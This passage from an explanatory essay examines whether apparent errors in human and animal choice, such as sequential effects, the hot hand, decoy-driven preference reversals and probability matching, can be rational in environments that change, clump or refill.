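| Alternation | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Three repetitions are enough to give the dynamic learner a strong expectation of another, and one alternation removes it. Under the approximation, this learner's estimate of the chance of another repetition never rises above about 0.76, no matter how long the run is.

### What the reaction times show

The two models make different predictions about later trials in the session. A fixed learner who has seen hundreds of trials should barely react to a short run, so sequential effects should fade, while a dynamic learner should keep reacting. Yu and Cohen compared the first 840 trials of the experiment with the remaining 720 and found equally strong effects in both.

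That is strong evidence against the idea that people both assume fixed odds and remember everything. It is weaker evidence that they expect change, because anything that made them forget old trials would have a similar effect.

Yu and Cohen estimated α from how quickly the influence of past trials faded. Each trial had about 57% as much influence as the one after it. The exact dynamic learner discounts past trials at this rate when α is 0.77, although the simpler formula gives 51% for the same α. Participants therefore behaved as though the repetition rate changed about once every four trials.

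This number varies too much from task to task to be read as a fact about the environment that shaped people's brains. Wilder, Jones and Mozer, in *Sequential effects reflect parallel learning of multiple environmental regularities*, found two places where the dynamic belief model got the order of the reaction times wrong. They built a version that tracks how common each symbol is as well as how often symbols repeat. It accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the average reaction times, up from 95.8%. This version fit the same experiment best when the odds changed about every three trials, but it fit an experiment in which people judged which way two dots had rotated best when they changed about every 35 trials.

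Yu and Cohen accept that the behaviour is a mistake in the random task. They use a standard model of fast decisions, in which evidence builds up until it reaches one of two thresholds, and an expectation moves the starting point towards one of them. In a random sequence the expectation is wrong as often as it is right. The time saved and the time lost roughly cancel out, but errors increase, because starting closer to the wrong threshold adds more errors than starting closer to the right one prevents. It is therefore correct to call these responses errors, but concluding from them that the whole learning rule is bad would be an overextended verdict.

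To test how long it would take to notice that the order is random, Yu and Cohen had their learner also estimate α from the data. With a truly random sequence, one version needed on the order of 50,000 trials, and the participants had only 1,560. Random sequences are hard to tell apart from sequences whose odds keep changing because both contain runs.

This can't be the whole explanation, since sequential effects also appear when experimenters tell people that the order is random. Yu and Cohen suggest that the brain may adjust to recent events without explicitly estimating how fast the world changes. They also mention that participants may not fully trust the experimenter.

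Expecting change may do less harm when the agent sees only the payoff of the option it picks. *Devaluation of Unchosen Options*, by Zhou, Guo and Yu, applies the dynamic belief model to bandit tasks, where people often stick with one option even though others are equally good. A learner who expects change becomes less sure about an option it has not tried lately, and its estimate moves back towards its initial expectation. If that expectation is low, the neglected option looks worse over time, and the learner keeps choosing the same one. According to Zhou and colleagues, this offsets much of the harm from wrongly assuming change, so the learner can do nearly as well as possible in a stable environment and still adapt in a changing one.

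### Forgetting without a belief in change

Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and Azeredo da Silveira (2024), in *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction*, think that people may forget old evidence because precise beliefs are hard to maintain. They object that the changing-world explanation does not account for why people fail to learn that the odds in these experiments are fixed. Other studies have found that people can learn how often conditions change and adjust to it.

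In their model, a learner updates by Bayes' rule but pays a cost for holding a precise belief. The learner settles on the belief that minimizes

(distance from the Bayesian answer) + λ × (precision of the belief),

where λ sets how much precision costs. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and precision is the negative of the distribution's entropy. The solution is to take the Bayesian answer and raise it to the power 1/(1 + λ), which flattens it. Because the learner does this again after every trial, older observations go through the flattening many times. If λ is 0.25, each observation counts for 80% as much as the one after it, and one from twenty trials earlier has about 1% of the weight of the newest. This is the same gradual forgetting as in the dynamic belief model, for a learner who never suspects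 that the odds have changed.

In the experiment, twenty people guessed which of two rods lightning would strike next in ten "towns", each with a different fixed probability. They watched 200 strikes in each town before making 200 guesses, so they had plenty of time to learn the odds. At every probability from 5% to 95%, they were still more likely to guess a rod if lightning had just struck it.

Call the rods A and B. At least when neither rod was much more likely than the other, people were less likely to guess A after the sequence A, B, A than after B, B, A, even though A appears more often in the first sequence. This makes sense if they were tracking which rod tends to follow which, because in A, B, A the first A is followed by B.

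The costly-precision model reproduces this pattern if the learner tracks such transitions. A rival version, in which people prefer to believe that the world is predictable, does not, even though it gave the best overall fit for 60% of participants. But the pattern does not help to decide between costly precision and a belief in change, because a learner who expected the transitions to shift would keep much the same fading record of them.

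In their published replies to the reviewers of *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction*, the researchers proposed an experiment that could separate the changing-world account from the cost account. If people saw all the observations at once, there would be no older evidence to discount. Their estimates should then become accurate if the changing-world account is right, but their beliefs would remain too vague if the cost account is right. Paying people for correct guesses might also help, since a higher reward should make precision worth the effort. Participants in the lightning task earned nothing for being right, which one reviewer raised as a weakness.

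The dispute affects what an evaluator can infer from the forgetting. If people forget because they expect change, that suggests their formative environment was changeable, but if they forget because precision takes effort, people from any environment would do it. In both cases, a forgetful learner will beat one who remembers everything if the target environment changes quickly enough.

### The hot hand

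In a 1985 study, Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Tversky called belief in the hot hand an illusion. Researchers have defended sports fans against this verdict in two very different ways. Some accept that basketball shots are independent and explain why people would expect streaks anyway. Others argue that the shots are not independent, so there was no illusion to explain.

Fawcett and colleagues (2014) treated the shots as independent. They suggested that people apply a general rule suited to a world where resources come in clumps. In such a world, someone who has just found a ripe fruit or caught a fish has good reason to try the same place again.

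This defence needs evidence that resources are clumped, and *Hot hand thinking in children*, by Wilke, DeLaBruere and colleagues, describes some. In an earlier study, Andreas Wilke and others mapped 15 kinds of resource, including geese, cows, forest, café seats and parking spaces. Clumped patterns were common, random ones much rarer, and evenly spread ones very rare. Wilke and Clark Barrett also had people search for things such as fruit trees and parking spaces in a computer game. Both Americans and the Shuar of Ecuador, who traditionally live partly by foraging, expected streaks in random sequences. Other researchers have found the same tendency in rhesus macaques.

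The study of children tested 346 three- to ten-year-olds in the United States and Germany. They helped a rabbit look for carrots at 40 places and guessed each time whether the next place would have one. Half of the places did, in random order. On average, the children's guesses implied that the outcome would change from one place to the next 44% of the time, when the true rate was 50%. The five- to seven-year-olds expected the longest streaks, with an implied rate of change of about 40%. Children aged eight and over were close to 50% on average, as were the 85 adults in the study.

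In another task, participants tapped a screen to show where 50 raindrops would land. The youngest children put almost all of them in clumps, and many adults did the same to a lesser degree. Some of the children's clumping may have occurred because tapping the same area repeatedly is easier for a small child. A strong bias at five is consistent with an inherited default, but a five-year-old has also had years of experience with a clumpy world. The adults' results on the carrot task show that people do not always expect clumps.

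People also sometimes expect a streak to end, as gamblers do when they think red is "due" at roulette. Rao and Hastie (2023), in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, link predictions that a streak will continue or end to what people believe is producing the sequence.

Expecting streaks does no harm when someone is guessing tosses of a fair coin, since every guess has the same chance of being right, but it loses money when outcomes tend to alternate. If they alternate 60% of the time, a player who always predicts a repeat is right on 40% of trials, and one who always predicts a change is right on 60%. In *Expectations of clumpy resources influence predictions of sequential events*, Scheibehenne, Todd and Wilke offered people a choice between such sequences and random ones. Most preferred the random sequences, and so missed the chance to do better than guessing. They went on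 expecting streaks despite extensive feedback. Science News' *In the Zone* reports that players made more losing bets on the alternating sequences as the 250 trials went on. Expecting streaks was a mistake in this game, however well it works in a forest.

The other defence of basketball fans is the correction that Gigerenzer cited. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy*, proved that the bias in the earlier four-shot example arises in any fixed number of independent trials, with any chance of success between 0 and 1, as long as the record has at least two more trials than the streak. Even with three flips of a fair coin, the average share of heads among flips straight after a head is only 5/12.

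To see why, imagine choosing at random one of the shots that came straight after three hits in a row. If that shot was a miss, none of the next three shots can also come after three hits. A record with a miss at that point therefore tends to contain fewer shots to choose from, so that shot is more likely to be picked and the random choice favours misses.

The 1985 study included an experiment with 26 college players, most of whom took 100 shots from a distance where the researchers expected them to hit about half. On average, they hit 49% after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses. The researchers could not distinguish this gap from zero. But over 100 shots, a player with a constant 50% chance would on average have a hit rate eight points lower after three or more hits than after three or more misses. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for each player's hit rate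 and number of shots, the average gap rose from 3 points to 13, slightly more than the figure Gigerenzer cited. For comparison, the best three-point shooter in the NBA in 2015–16 was 12 points above the median one.

They checked the result by shuffling each player's hits and misses many times and comparing the real order with the shuffled ones. This method avoids the bias and gave a consistent result. Corrected figures from other controlled shooting studies ranged from 4 to 18 points. *Toward an Ecological Theory of Rationality* (2017) gives another reason to distrust earlier failures to find streaks. Its simulations showed that standard randomness tests could miss a process in which success improved later performance, if the improvement stayed within realistic limits.

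The evidence from real games is less clear. Pelechrinis and Winston (2022), in *The hot hand in the wild*, found that some players have a hot hand during games, but the average player does worse than expected after several successful shots. Miller and Sanjurjo point out that opponents have a reason to guard a hot player more closely, which could hide the effect. Molyneux (2017) argues that results across many sports are only slightly streakier than chance, and that players' health explains some of the difference. On this view, people who believe in a powerful hot hand are still mistaken.

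Both sides could be right, since an effect can be real and people can still exaggerate it. Miller and Sanjurjo themselves think players and coaches may sometimes see a hot hand that isn't there.

### When past conditions predict future ones

An animal in a changing world may also need to learn the pattern of change. This could explain why the honeybees described earlier were more likely to abandon a weak sugar solution if they were used to a strong one. Biologists call this a negative *contrast effect*. A positive contrast effect is a stronger response to good conditions after bad ones.

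Fawcett and colleagues describe a model in which an animal's conditions switch between two states, such as plenty and scarcity. If scarcity ends with probability *c* per day, it lasts 1/*c* days on average. The animal can see the current state but does not know *c*, so it has to estimate *c* from experience.

Suppose that scarcity lasts two days on average in one kind of habitat (*c* = 0.5) and twenty in another (*c* = 0.05). An animal that has mostly known plenty is 90% sure that it lives in the first kind. When food runs short, it should put the chance of improvement the next day at 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 46%. An animal that has mostly known scarcity is only 10% sure that it lives in the first kind, so it should put the chance at about 10%. Although both face the same shortage, the first animal has much more reason to save its energy and wait. If an experimenter has permanently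 lowered the reward, however, that animal gains nothing by waiting.

Contrast effects should therefore be strongest in species whose food supply fluctuates a lot, such as those that eat nectar or fruit. Researchers have found the effects in honeybees, bumblebees, starlings and several mammals, but not in goldfish, toads, pond turtles, chickens or pigeons. Fawcett and colleagues do not claim this list confirms the prediction. Related species may have inherited similar nervous systems, and a proper test would need measurements of how much each species' environment varies. The same group of models also applies to intransitive choice.

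Changing conditions can even favour animals that seem to misjudge the odds. Biologists call an animal's behaviour *optimistic* if it would bring the best short-term results in better conditions than the animal faces, and *pessimistic* if it would do so in worse conditions. Fawcett and colleagues give the example of an animal that must survive a certain number of days before it can breed and doesn't know how many predators are around.

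In an invented example, predators are common or scarce with equal probability, and an animal needs to survive ten days. A cautious animal hides more and eats less. Its chance of surviving a day is 50% when predators are common and 95% when they are scarce. For a bold animal, the chances are 30% and 99%. Averaged over both conditions, the cautious animal is more likely to survive any one day, at 72.5% against 64.5%.

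| Pattern of danger | Cautious animal survives ten days | Bold animal survives ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Changes independently each day | 4% | 1% |
| Stays the same for all ten days | 30% | 45% |

When danger persists, both animals will almost certainly die if predators are common, so their behaviour matters only if predators are scarce. Natural selection therefore favours the bold animal, which acts as though predators were scarce even though they are just as likely to be common. An evaluator who judged each day separately would say the bold animal was taking foolish risks.

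Over many generations, selection can favour either pessimism or optimism. If few offspring leave the patch of land where they were born, one bad spell can wipe out a whole family line, so selection favours pessimism. If more of them leave, the line can survive through relatives elsewhere. When good conditions also tend to last, a family that exploits them can multiply for several generations in a row, and selection favours optimism.

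The theory can predict either bias, so finding an optimistic animal does little to support it unless someone also measures how far the animals disperse and how long good conditions last. Fawcett and colleagues suggest testing it more directly by breeding fruit flies or nematode worms under different patterns of change and seeing whether different biases evolve.

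## Consistent preferences when options may return

The conjunction rule holds however much the world changes, but applying the rules for consistent preferences can require knowing about the environment, even though the rules themselves contain no probabilities or facts about it. An evaluator has to decide when two options count as the same, and that can depend on what will be available later.

### Three conditions on preferences

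- *Transitivity*: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Regularity*: adding an option never makes an agent more likely to choose one of the options that were already there.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: adding or removing an option does not change the relative odds of choosing between the others.

Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, write the last two as formulas. If *S* is a set of options and *S*′ is a larger set that contains it, regularity requires

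P(*i* | *S*′) ≤ P(*i* | *S*)

for every option *i* in *S*, while independence requires

P(*i* | *S*) / P(*j* | *S*) = P(*i* | *S*′) / P(*j* | *S*′)

for every pair *i* and *j* in *S*. Independence is the stricter condition. Suppose a diner orders fish 60% of the time and pasta 40%. The restaurant adds a second fish dish, and the diner now orders each fish dish 30% of the time and pasta 40%. The odds of the original fish against pasta have changed from 3:2 to 3:4, which violates independence. Regularity survives because neither of the original dishes has become more popular. If pasta had risen to 50%, the diner would have violated both.

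The usual reason for these conditions is that an agent that violates them cannot have a stable scale of value. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of numbers assigned to the three options will match its choices. Another reason, described earlier, is that a trader could exploit the cycle.

Everyone in the debate accepts that the conditions apply only while the agent and the options stay the same. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) gives the example of a diner nobody would call irrational, who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later.

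### When an uneaten item changes the choice

Consider a forager whose foods take different amounts of time to eat. Item A gives 10 units of energy in 10 minutes, B gives 5 in 2 minutes, and C gives 1 in 1 minute. The forager cannot look for other food while it eats, so each minute costs it whatever it would have gained elsewhere. If *g* is the long-run rate of gain available elsewhere, the best item is the one with the highest value of

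gain − *g* × duration.

| Item | Value in a poor place (*g* = 0.5) | Value in a rich place (*g* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 3 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 |

Adding up everything the forager gains in ten minutes gives the same answer. In the poor place, A brings 10 units. B brings 5 and leaves eight minutes to find another 4, for a total of 9. In the rich place, the forager can find another 8 in those eight minutes, so the total with B is 13. The best choice switches from A to B when *g* rises above 0.625.

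Now suppose that C grows only in rich places, where it is always in sight. A forager that sees only A and B should take A. If it also sees C, it should take B. Adding C raises the chance of choosing B from 0% to 100%, even though the forager never eats C. This violates both regularity and independence.

A similar item can produce a cycle. Replace C with D, which also grows only in rich places but gives 3 units in 1 minute:

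| Items in sight | Rate *g* | Values | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 5 and 4 | A |
| B and D | 1 | 3 and 2 | B |
| A and D | 1 | 0 and 2 | D |

The forager takes A over B, B over D, and D over A, and each of these choices is the best one available.

McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, proved that the best choices for an animal that maximizes its long-run rate of food gain can violate transitivity and independence. In their model, each type of prey takes some time to eat and may appear or disappear as time passes, so the prey in view now is a clue to what the animal will find when it finishes eating. Its best choice can depend on whether a current option is about to vanish or a better one is likely to come back. The violations occur for some combinations of energy, eating time and probability, but the model does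 not show how often those combinations occur in nature.

The same reasoning could apply to people. University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* describes a small property developer who buys, renovates and sells one house at a time. The developer might sensibly prefer house B to house A when only those two are for sale, but prefer A when a third house is also on the market, because the houses take different amounts of time to renovate.

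Unlike that model, earlier ones relied on the animal's own condition, as in an argument about insurance that Fawcett and colleagues describe. An animal has to avoid both starvation and predators. When it is well fed it should feed where it is safe, and when it is close to starving it should go wherever it is most likely to find food, even if that is dangerous. Suppose its reserves are middling and it can choose between a safe patch with little food and a slightly riskier one with more. If there is also a dangerous patch full of food nearby, the animal can stay in the safe patch because it has somewhere to go in an emergency. Without the dangerous patch, it may need to take the slightly riskier one now to build up its reserves. The dangerous patch therefore makes the safe one more attractive, even if the animal never has to use it.

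This works only if the dangerous patch is likely to still be there later. Fawcett and colleagues point out that without autocorrelation, one option's presence would not affect the value of another. Waksberg and colleagues had argued that irregular choice could beat rational choice even without autocorrelation, but their model included only rules that ignored the animal's current reserves, which left out the best rule.

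### Hungry starlings and inconsistent worms

Many experiments on inconsistent choice use a *decoy*, an extra option that is worse than at least one of the others. When people choose between two options, adding a decoy that is clearly worse than only one of them can make that option more popular, which psychologists call the *attraction effect*. Researchers have also reported decoy effects in other organisms, from hummingbirds to slime moulds.

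Schuck-Paim and colleagues suspected that hunger might explain some of the animal results. An experimenter can tell people what the options are, but an animal has to learn by trying them, and a decoy can change how much the animal eats while learning. They trained starlings on one option that gave more food and another that gave it sooner. Both gave the same amount of food per second of delay, and each of the two decoys gave half as much. One decoy left the birds better fed over a session than the other.

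The experimenters first left out the decoys and gave the birds extra food to imitate each decoy's effect on intake. The hungrier birds preferred the larger meal more strongly. Six other starlings trained with the decoys and showed a similar pattern, although it fell just short of statistical significance. For a final group of six, extra food evened out intake, and the difference disappeared. The first experiment is good evidence that hunger alone can shift choices as a decoy seems to. The last is weaker evidence that decoys have no other effect, because an experiment with six birds could easily miss a small one.

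Schuck-Paim and colleagues also reinterpreted a study of grey jays that seemed to show an irrational effect of past options. One group had been choosing between one raisin and three, while the other could only get one at a time. Both groups then chose between one raisin 30 centimetres inside a tube and three raisins 70 centimetres in, where a jay would probably feel less safe. The second group was keener on the three raisins. It had already collected only about 25 raisins per bird, compared with about 62 in the first group, so it may have had more to gain from taking the risk. Schuck-Paim and colleagues do not claim that hunger explains every inconsistency in animals.

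Past hunger can also affect preferences. Birds, insects and fish tend to prefer a food source they learned about while hungry, even over an equally good or better one, a pattern called *state-dependent valuation*. Fawcett and colleagues cite simulations in which this preference evolves when conditions shift slowly between rich and poor, the best food differs between the two, and the animal cannot see which it is in. Low reserves are then evidence that conditions are poor, which is when choosing the right food matters most.

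The value an animal places on an option can depend on which alternatives were present when it learned about that option. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2013), in *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, trained starlings on keys presented one at a time, which delivered food after 5 or 10 seconds in one setting and after 10 or 20 seconds in another. When the seven birds that completed the experiment chose between the two 10-second keys, 69.7% of their choices went to the one that had been the faster key in its setting. Their pecking showed that they had not misjudged either delay.

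This preference did them no harm, since the two keys were equally good. When the birds chose between that key and the 5-second one, they took the faster key about 80% of the time. They also took no longer to choose between two keys than to respond to one, which suggests that they were not comparing the options when they chose. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that wild animals usually meet food one item at a time and seldom need to compare. In Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), the biologist Tanya Latty similarly says that a forager usually has to decide whether to eat an item or keep looking. Eating the item makes sense when it is better than what the surroundings usually offer.

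Other inconsistencies may have nothing to do with what the animal expects. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that worms preferred one smell to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The researchers traced this cycle to interactions within single sensory neurons. They also ruled out the possibility that it came from pooling the choices of different worms. Pooled choices can form a cycle even when each animal is consistent. If one animal ranks three options ABC, another BCA and another CAB, two out of three prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The worms' cycle looks more like a limit of their nervous system than a response to the food they expect.

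Preference cycles are far from universal, so an evaluator who finds one has to explain it. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* lists transitive choices in primates, birds, fish, bees and slime moulds. When male fruit flies chose between pairs of females from ten inbred strains, their choices ranked all ten strains without contradiction. Starlings have passed tests of both transitivity and independence.

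### Describing the options in full

The main reply to McNamara and colleagues is that their animal never violates the axioms. The economist Herbert Gintis told Nature News that the results were not anomalous, because the animal really has more than three options. Taking A when the place is rich leads to a different future than taking A when it is poor. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, a forum post about the model, similarly argues that someone can prefer A to B when more B is likely to turn up later without preferring A to B in all circumstances.

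The forager's cycle disappears once the options include what happens next:

| What the forager does | Units gained in ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Eats B, then searches a rich place | 13 |
| Eats D, then searches a rich place | 12 |
| Eats A, in either place | 10 |
| Eats B, then searches a poor place | 9 |

All three of its choices follow this one ranking. It takes A over B in the poor place (10 against 9), B over D in the rich place (13 against 12) and D over A in the rich place (12 against 10). The evaluator saw a cycle because they misdescribed the test, treating B as the same option in both places.

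The reply also applies to entire decision rules. Fawcett and colleagues note that the axioms concern one-off choices, and that such a choice could be between rules covering every situation an animal might meet in its life. Each rule has an average long-run gain. These averages are numbers, so they cannot form a cycle, and an agent that picks the rule with the highest average satisfies the axioms.

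Full descriptions also show how a trader could exploit the forager by manipulating its evidence. If the forager knows it is in a rich place, it will swap A for D and D for B, but it won't swap B back for A. However, a trader can make the same place look poor by hiding every D, and then the forager will swap B for A too.

Critics of this reply worry that if an evaluator can always split an option in two, no behaviour can violate transitivity. Someone who chooses A over B, B over C and C over A could say that "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" are different options. The axioms would then rule out no behaviour, so satisfying them would be no achievement.

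The philosopher John Broome discusses this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991). His example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks staying would be cowardly. Maurice can say that staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. Broome answers that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's defence therefore succeeds only if avoiding cowardice is a good enough reason for his preference.

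This limit preserves the axioms, but they can no longer test consistency alone, because the evaluator must first judge which differences are worth caring about. Other philosophers, such as Philip Pettit, would use the agent's own desires to decide which differences count. That avoids imposing the evaluator's values, but it makes the axioms easier to satisfy.

The forager easily passes Broome's test because its goal is food, and eating B brings four more units in a rich place than in a poor one. Someone who would take a mango from a full bowl but declines the last one out of politeness also has a recognizable reason. The description "A when the alternative was B" gives no reason until someone explains why the alternative matters.

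Even a plausible explanation for a real animal's choices needs evidence. In *A phantom decoy shifts wild forager decisions in a natural environment*, Jarvis, Banks and colleagues (2026) offered wild swamp wallabies two foods that they liked equally, the first with more nitrogen and the second with more sugar. At some sites, the wallabies had also had two days' access to a third food, which was better than the first in nitrogen and equal to it in sugar. This food was then covered with wire mesh, so they could smell it but not eat it. Wallabies at these sites were more likely to switch away from the first food, which resembled the third, than wallabies at sites without the third food.

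The wallabies' choices could be defended if they expected the covered food to return and took sugar now, planning to get nitrogen later, but the experiment did not test this. Such a plan also would not explain their choices when all three foods were available. They then seemed to choose at random, and picked the third food least often, even though they had preferred it to each of the others in pairs. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that three options may have overloaded them.

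One way to test such explanations is to stop current options from predicting future ones. Latty has suggested training animals on foods with different chances of disappearing and reappearing. If the animals learn those chances, and their inconsistency depends on expecting options to return, the inconsistency should change as the chances do. An inconsistency that stays the same would favour an explanation like the one for the worms.

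### When one question is enough

The question "Would you rather have A or B?", asked about jobs, houses or meals, leaves details unspecified. The options may take different amounts of time, and the person answering may infer from them what else is available. Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A is therefore weak evidence of irrationality, at least until the evaluator has asked what the person was assuming.

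The evaluator can close these gaps, including those in the transitivity items of language model benchmarks. Suppose each option is a sum of money with a stated chance of winning it, the experimenter picks the pairs at random, and the participant will play one chosen gamble immediately, with no further choices or gambles afterwards. If the participant understands all this, the alternatives carry no information about the future, and each gamble is the same whatever it is paired with. Someone who strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A under these conditions cannot justify this cycle by saying that options may return. They would need some other reason that passes Broome's test, such as a promise to a friend that applies only to one pair.

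The attraction effect can occur in tasks that are nearly as closed. Rath and colleagues showed people shapes on a screen, including two of equal area and a smaller decoy. With star-like shapes, the decoy made people more likely to choose the shape that was easier to recognize as bigger than the decoy. None of the shapes was a food option that might return later. The inconsistency did no harm because the two areas were equal, and comparing each shape with the decoy may be a reasonable way to judge sizes that are hard to see. But Rath and colleagues found no attraction effect with rectangles arranged in a triangle, and another team found none when people chose between films.

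Closing the gaps settles whether a choice was a mistake in the test, but the rule behind the choice may still be a good one. Suppose an experimenter puts the forager in a poor place and offers it A and D, which it has only seen together in rich places. It takes D and gets 2.5 units less over the next ten minutes than it would have by taking A. If the experimenter keeps making this offer and the forager never learns that D no longer signals a rich place, it will lose the same amount every time.

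## Probability matching and the search for patterns

Probability matching is probably the most studied apparent error in repeated choice. It loses money in the light game, but it could make sense in an environment where outcomes follow a pattern, where rewards run out and come back, or where one piece of bad luck can wipe out a population. It can also help when others compete for the same reward. Researchers have proposed all of these explanations, but the explanations fit different experiments.

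### Looking for a pattern

If the light repeats green, green, red forever, a player who has learned the pattern guesses green on two-thirds of trials and is always right. Anyone who predicts a sequence perfectly chooses each colour as often as it appears, so their choices look like probability matching.

Feher da Silva and Baldo (2012), in *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making*, compared what a search for patterns can gain with what it can cost. Let *p* be the share of trials on which the more common colour appears. Finding a pattern raises accuracy from *p* to 1, a gain of 1 − *p*. Matching without finding one lowers accuracy from *p* to *p*² + (1 − *p*)², a loss of

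(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1).

The loss is smaller than the gain, since 2*p* − 1 is less than 1 whenever *p* is. If *p* is two-thirds, the gain is 1/3 and the loss is 1/9. A player who must choose between searching and maximizing, and who always finds a pattern if there is one, should therefore search if more than a quarter of sequences have a pattern.

They also simulated the evolution of artificial animals with very simple neural networks. Each population had to predict one repeating string of ones and zeros, between 3 and 729 digits long. When the string was short enough to learn, the animals evolved to predict it almost perfectly, but when they then met the same digits in random order, they matched and scored about 56%. Animals that had evolved with strings too long to learn always chose the more common digit, even when the order was random, and then scored about 67%. The simulation shows that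 matching can be a by-product of a useful ability to learn patterns. But each population evolved with only one string, so selection had never favoured animals that could recognize a random sequence and stop looking for a pattern.

There is some evidence that people who match are looking for patterns. According to *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (Koehler and James, 2009), Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Lael Schooler found that people who matched when outcomes were random were more likely to find and use a pattern when there was one.

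If people match because of what they suspect about how the outcomes arise, changing their suspicions should change their choices. In *Alterations in choice behavior by manipulations of world model*, Green, Benson and colleagues (2010) gave people cues that suggested different ways the outcomes might arise, while keeping the outcomes statistically identical. The cues strongly affected people's choices. Those who believed they had some control over the task were much more likely to maximize than those who were unsure how it worked.

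Green and colleagues also showed that an ideal Bayesian learner will match if it starts with plausible but wrong beliefs about how the outcomes arise. It does so even though it picks the option it thinks is best on every trial. For example, a player who wrongly believes that the light is streaky will always guess the last colour shown.

However, searching for patterns may not be the main reason people lose money. In *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues (2017) had 84 young adults each predict 300 times whether a ball would appear on the left or the right. It appeared on one side 70% of the time, at random, and nobody told the participants how the computer chose. Over the last 100 trials, they picked the more common side 77% of the time, which is closer to matching than to maximizing.

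The researchers fitted a model in which a person remembers the last few outcomes and learns which guess earns the most reward after each combination. They estimated that 85% of participants searched for patterns, nearly all of them using only the last one or two outcomes. But they estimated that this search had an impact of only 6% on performance, compared with 13% for recency and 19% for exploration, which in their model means choosing partly at random. Participants could not learn anything by exploring, because they saw where the ball appeared whatever they guessed.

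Feher da Silva and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about how the outcomes arise causes all three. Someone who thinks perfect prediction is possible has a reason to keep trying new things, and may take repeated failure as a sign that the odds have changed. This fits an earlier finding that people did better when experimenters frequently told them they could not predict every outcome.

Koehler and James ask why people who are looking for a pattern don't maximize in the meantime. A player in the light game could guess green every time and still watch for a pattern, without giving anything up.

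One explanation, from Ori Plonsky and colleagues, is that people looking for patterns rely on small samples of past trials. Someone who suspects that the next colour depends on the last three will consider only earlier trials that followed the same three colours, and there may be very few of these. In a small sample, the rarer colour is often in the majority by chance. A player who always went with the majority of three random trials would guess green 78% of the time. Such players choose the colour that was more common in the trials they considered, but they ignore most of the evidence available.

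### Rewards that run out and come back

Biologists also say that animals "match", but they usually mean something different. Suppose an animal makes *n*₁ attempts at one option and *n*₂ at another, and that *s*₁ and *s*₂ of these attempts succeed. The animal obeys the *matching law* if

*n*₁/(*n*₁ + *n*₂) = *s*₁/(*s*₁ + *s*₂).

This is equivalent to *s*₁/*n*₁ = *s*₂/*n*₂, which means that attempts at both options succeed at the same rate. Probability matchers in the light game break this law, because 70% of their green guesses succeed and 30% of their red ones do. A player who maximizes satisfies it trivially, since all the guesses and successes are green.

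In *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal*, Guo and Hermundstad (2025) worked out when following the matching law earns the most reward. In their model, each option is either full or empty. Visiting a full option yields the reward and empties the option, which refills after some time. The animal visits each option at random times but at a fixed average rate.

Take a berry bush that starts to grow a new berry when the forager picks the old one. If the berry takes an average time *T* to grow and the forager makes *p* visits per hour, it makes *pT* wasted visits on average for each successful one. The share of visits that succeed is therefore

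*P* = 1/(1 + *pT*),

and the forager collects *p*/(1 + *pT*) berries per hour. The value of slightly more frequent visits is the derivative of this with respect to *p*, which is 1/(1 + *pT*)², or *P*².

A forager with a limited number of visits should divide them so that an extra visit is worth the same at both bushes. Otherwise it could gain by moving visits from one to the other. An extra visit is worth *P*², so the two values are equal when *P* is the same at both bushes, as the matching law requires.

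Suppose the forager can make eight visits an hour. One bush takes 10 minutes on average to grow a new berry, and the other takes 30:

| Visits per hour to fast and slow bush | Share of visits that succeed | Berries per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 0 | 43% at the fast bush | 3.43 |
| 4 and 4 | 60% and 33% | 3.73 |
| 6 and 2 | 50% and 50% | 4.00 |

Always visiting the bush that refills faster is the worst of these plans, because the forager keeps finding it empty while the other one has berries.

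The result depends on how the options refill. Some refill on a schedule that the forager does not affect, such as a pail that collects rain. Others start refilling from scratch after every visit, even an unsuccessful one, such as a beehive whose bees flee when disturbed. If all the options are of the same kind, the matching law is still optimal as long as their refilling times follow the same type of distribution, even if some refill faster than others.

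Following the matching law may not be the best policy when the options refill in different ways. Suppose one option is a berry bush and the other is a pail that fills at regular intervals of length *T*. If the forager visits the pail at rate *p*, an extra visit is worth e^(−*pT*) of a reward, and the share of visits that succeed is (1 − e^(−*pT*))/*pT*. When the forager divides its visits in the best way, an extra visit is worth the same at both options. If that value is a quarter of a reward, 50% of visits to the bush succeed, compared with 54% of visits to the pail. The matching law requires these shares to be equal, and the forager would do slightly worse by following it. Guo and Hermundstad found that the gap between the best policy and the best one that obeys the law can be much larger where rewards return slowly.

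Psychologists often train animals on *interval schedules*, in which a reward becomes available again after some time, much as with the berry bushes. An evaluator who said that an animal on such a schedule should always choose the richer option would be misdescribing the test.

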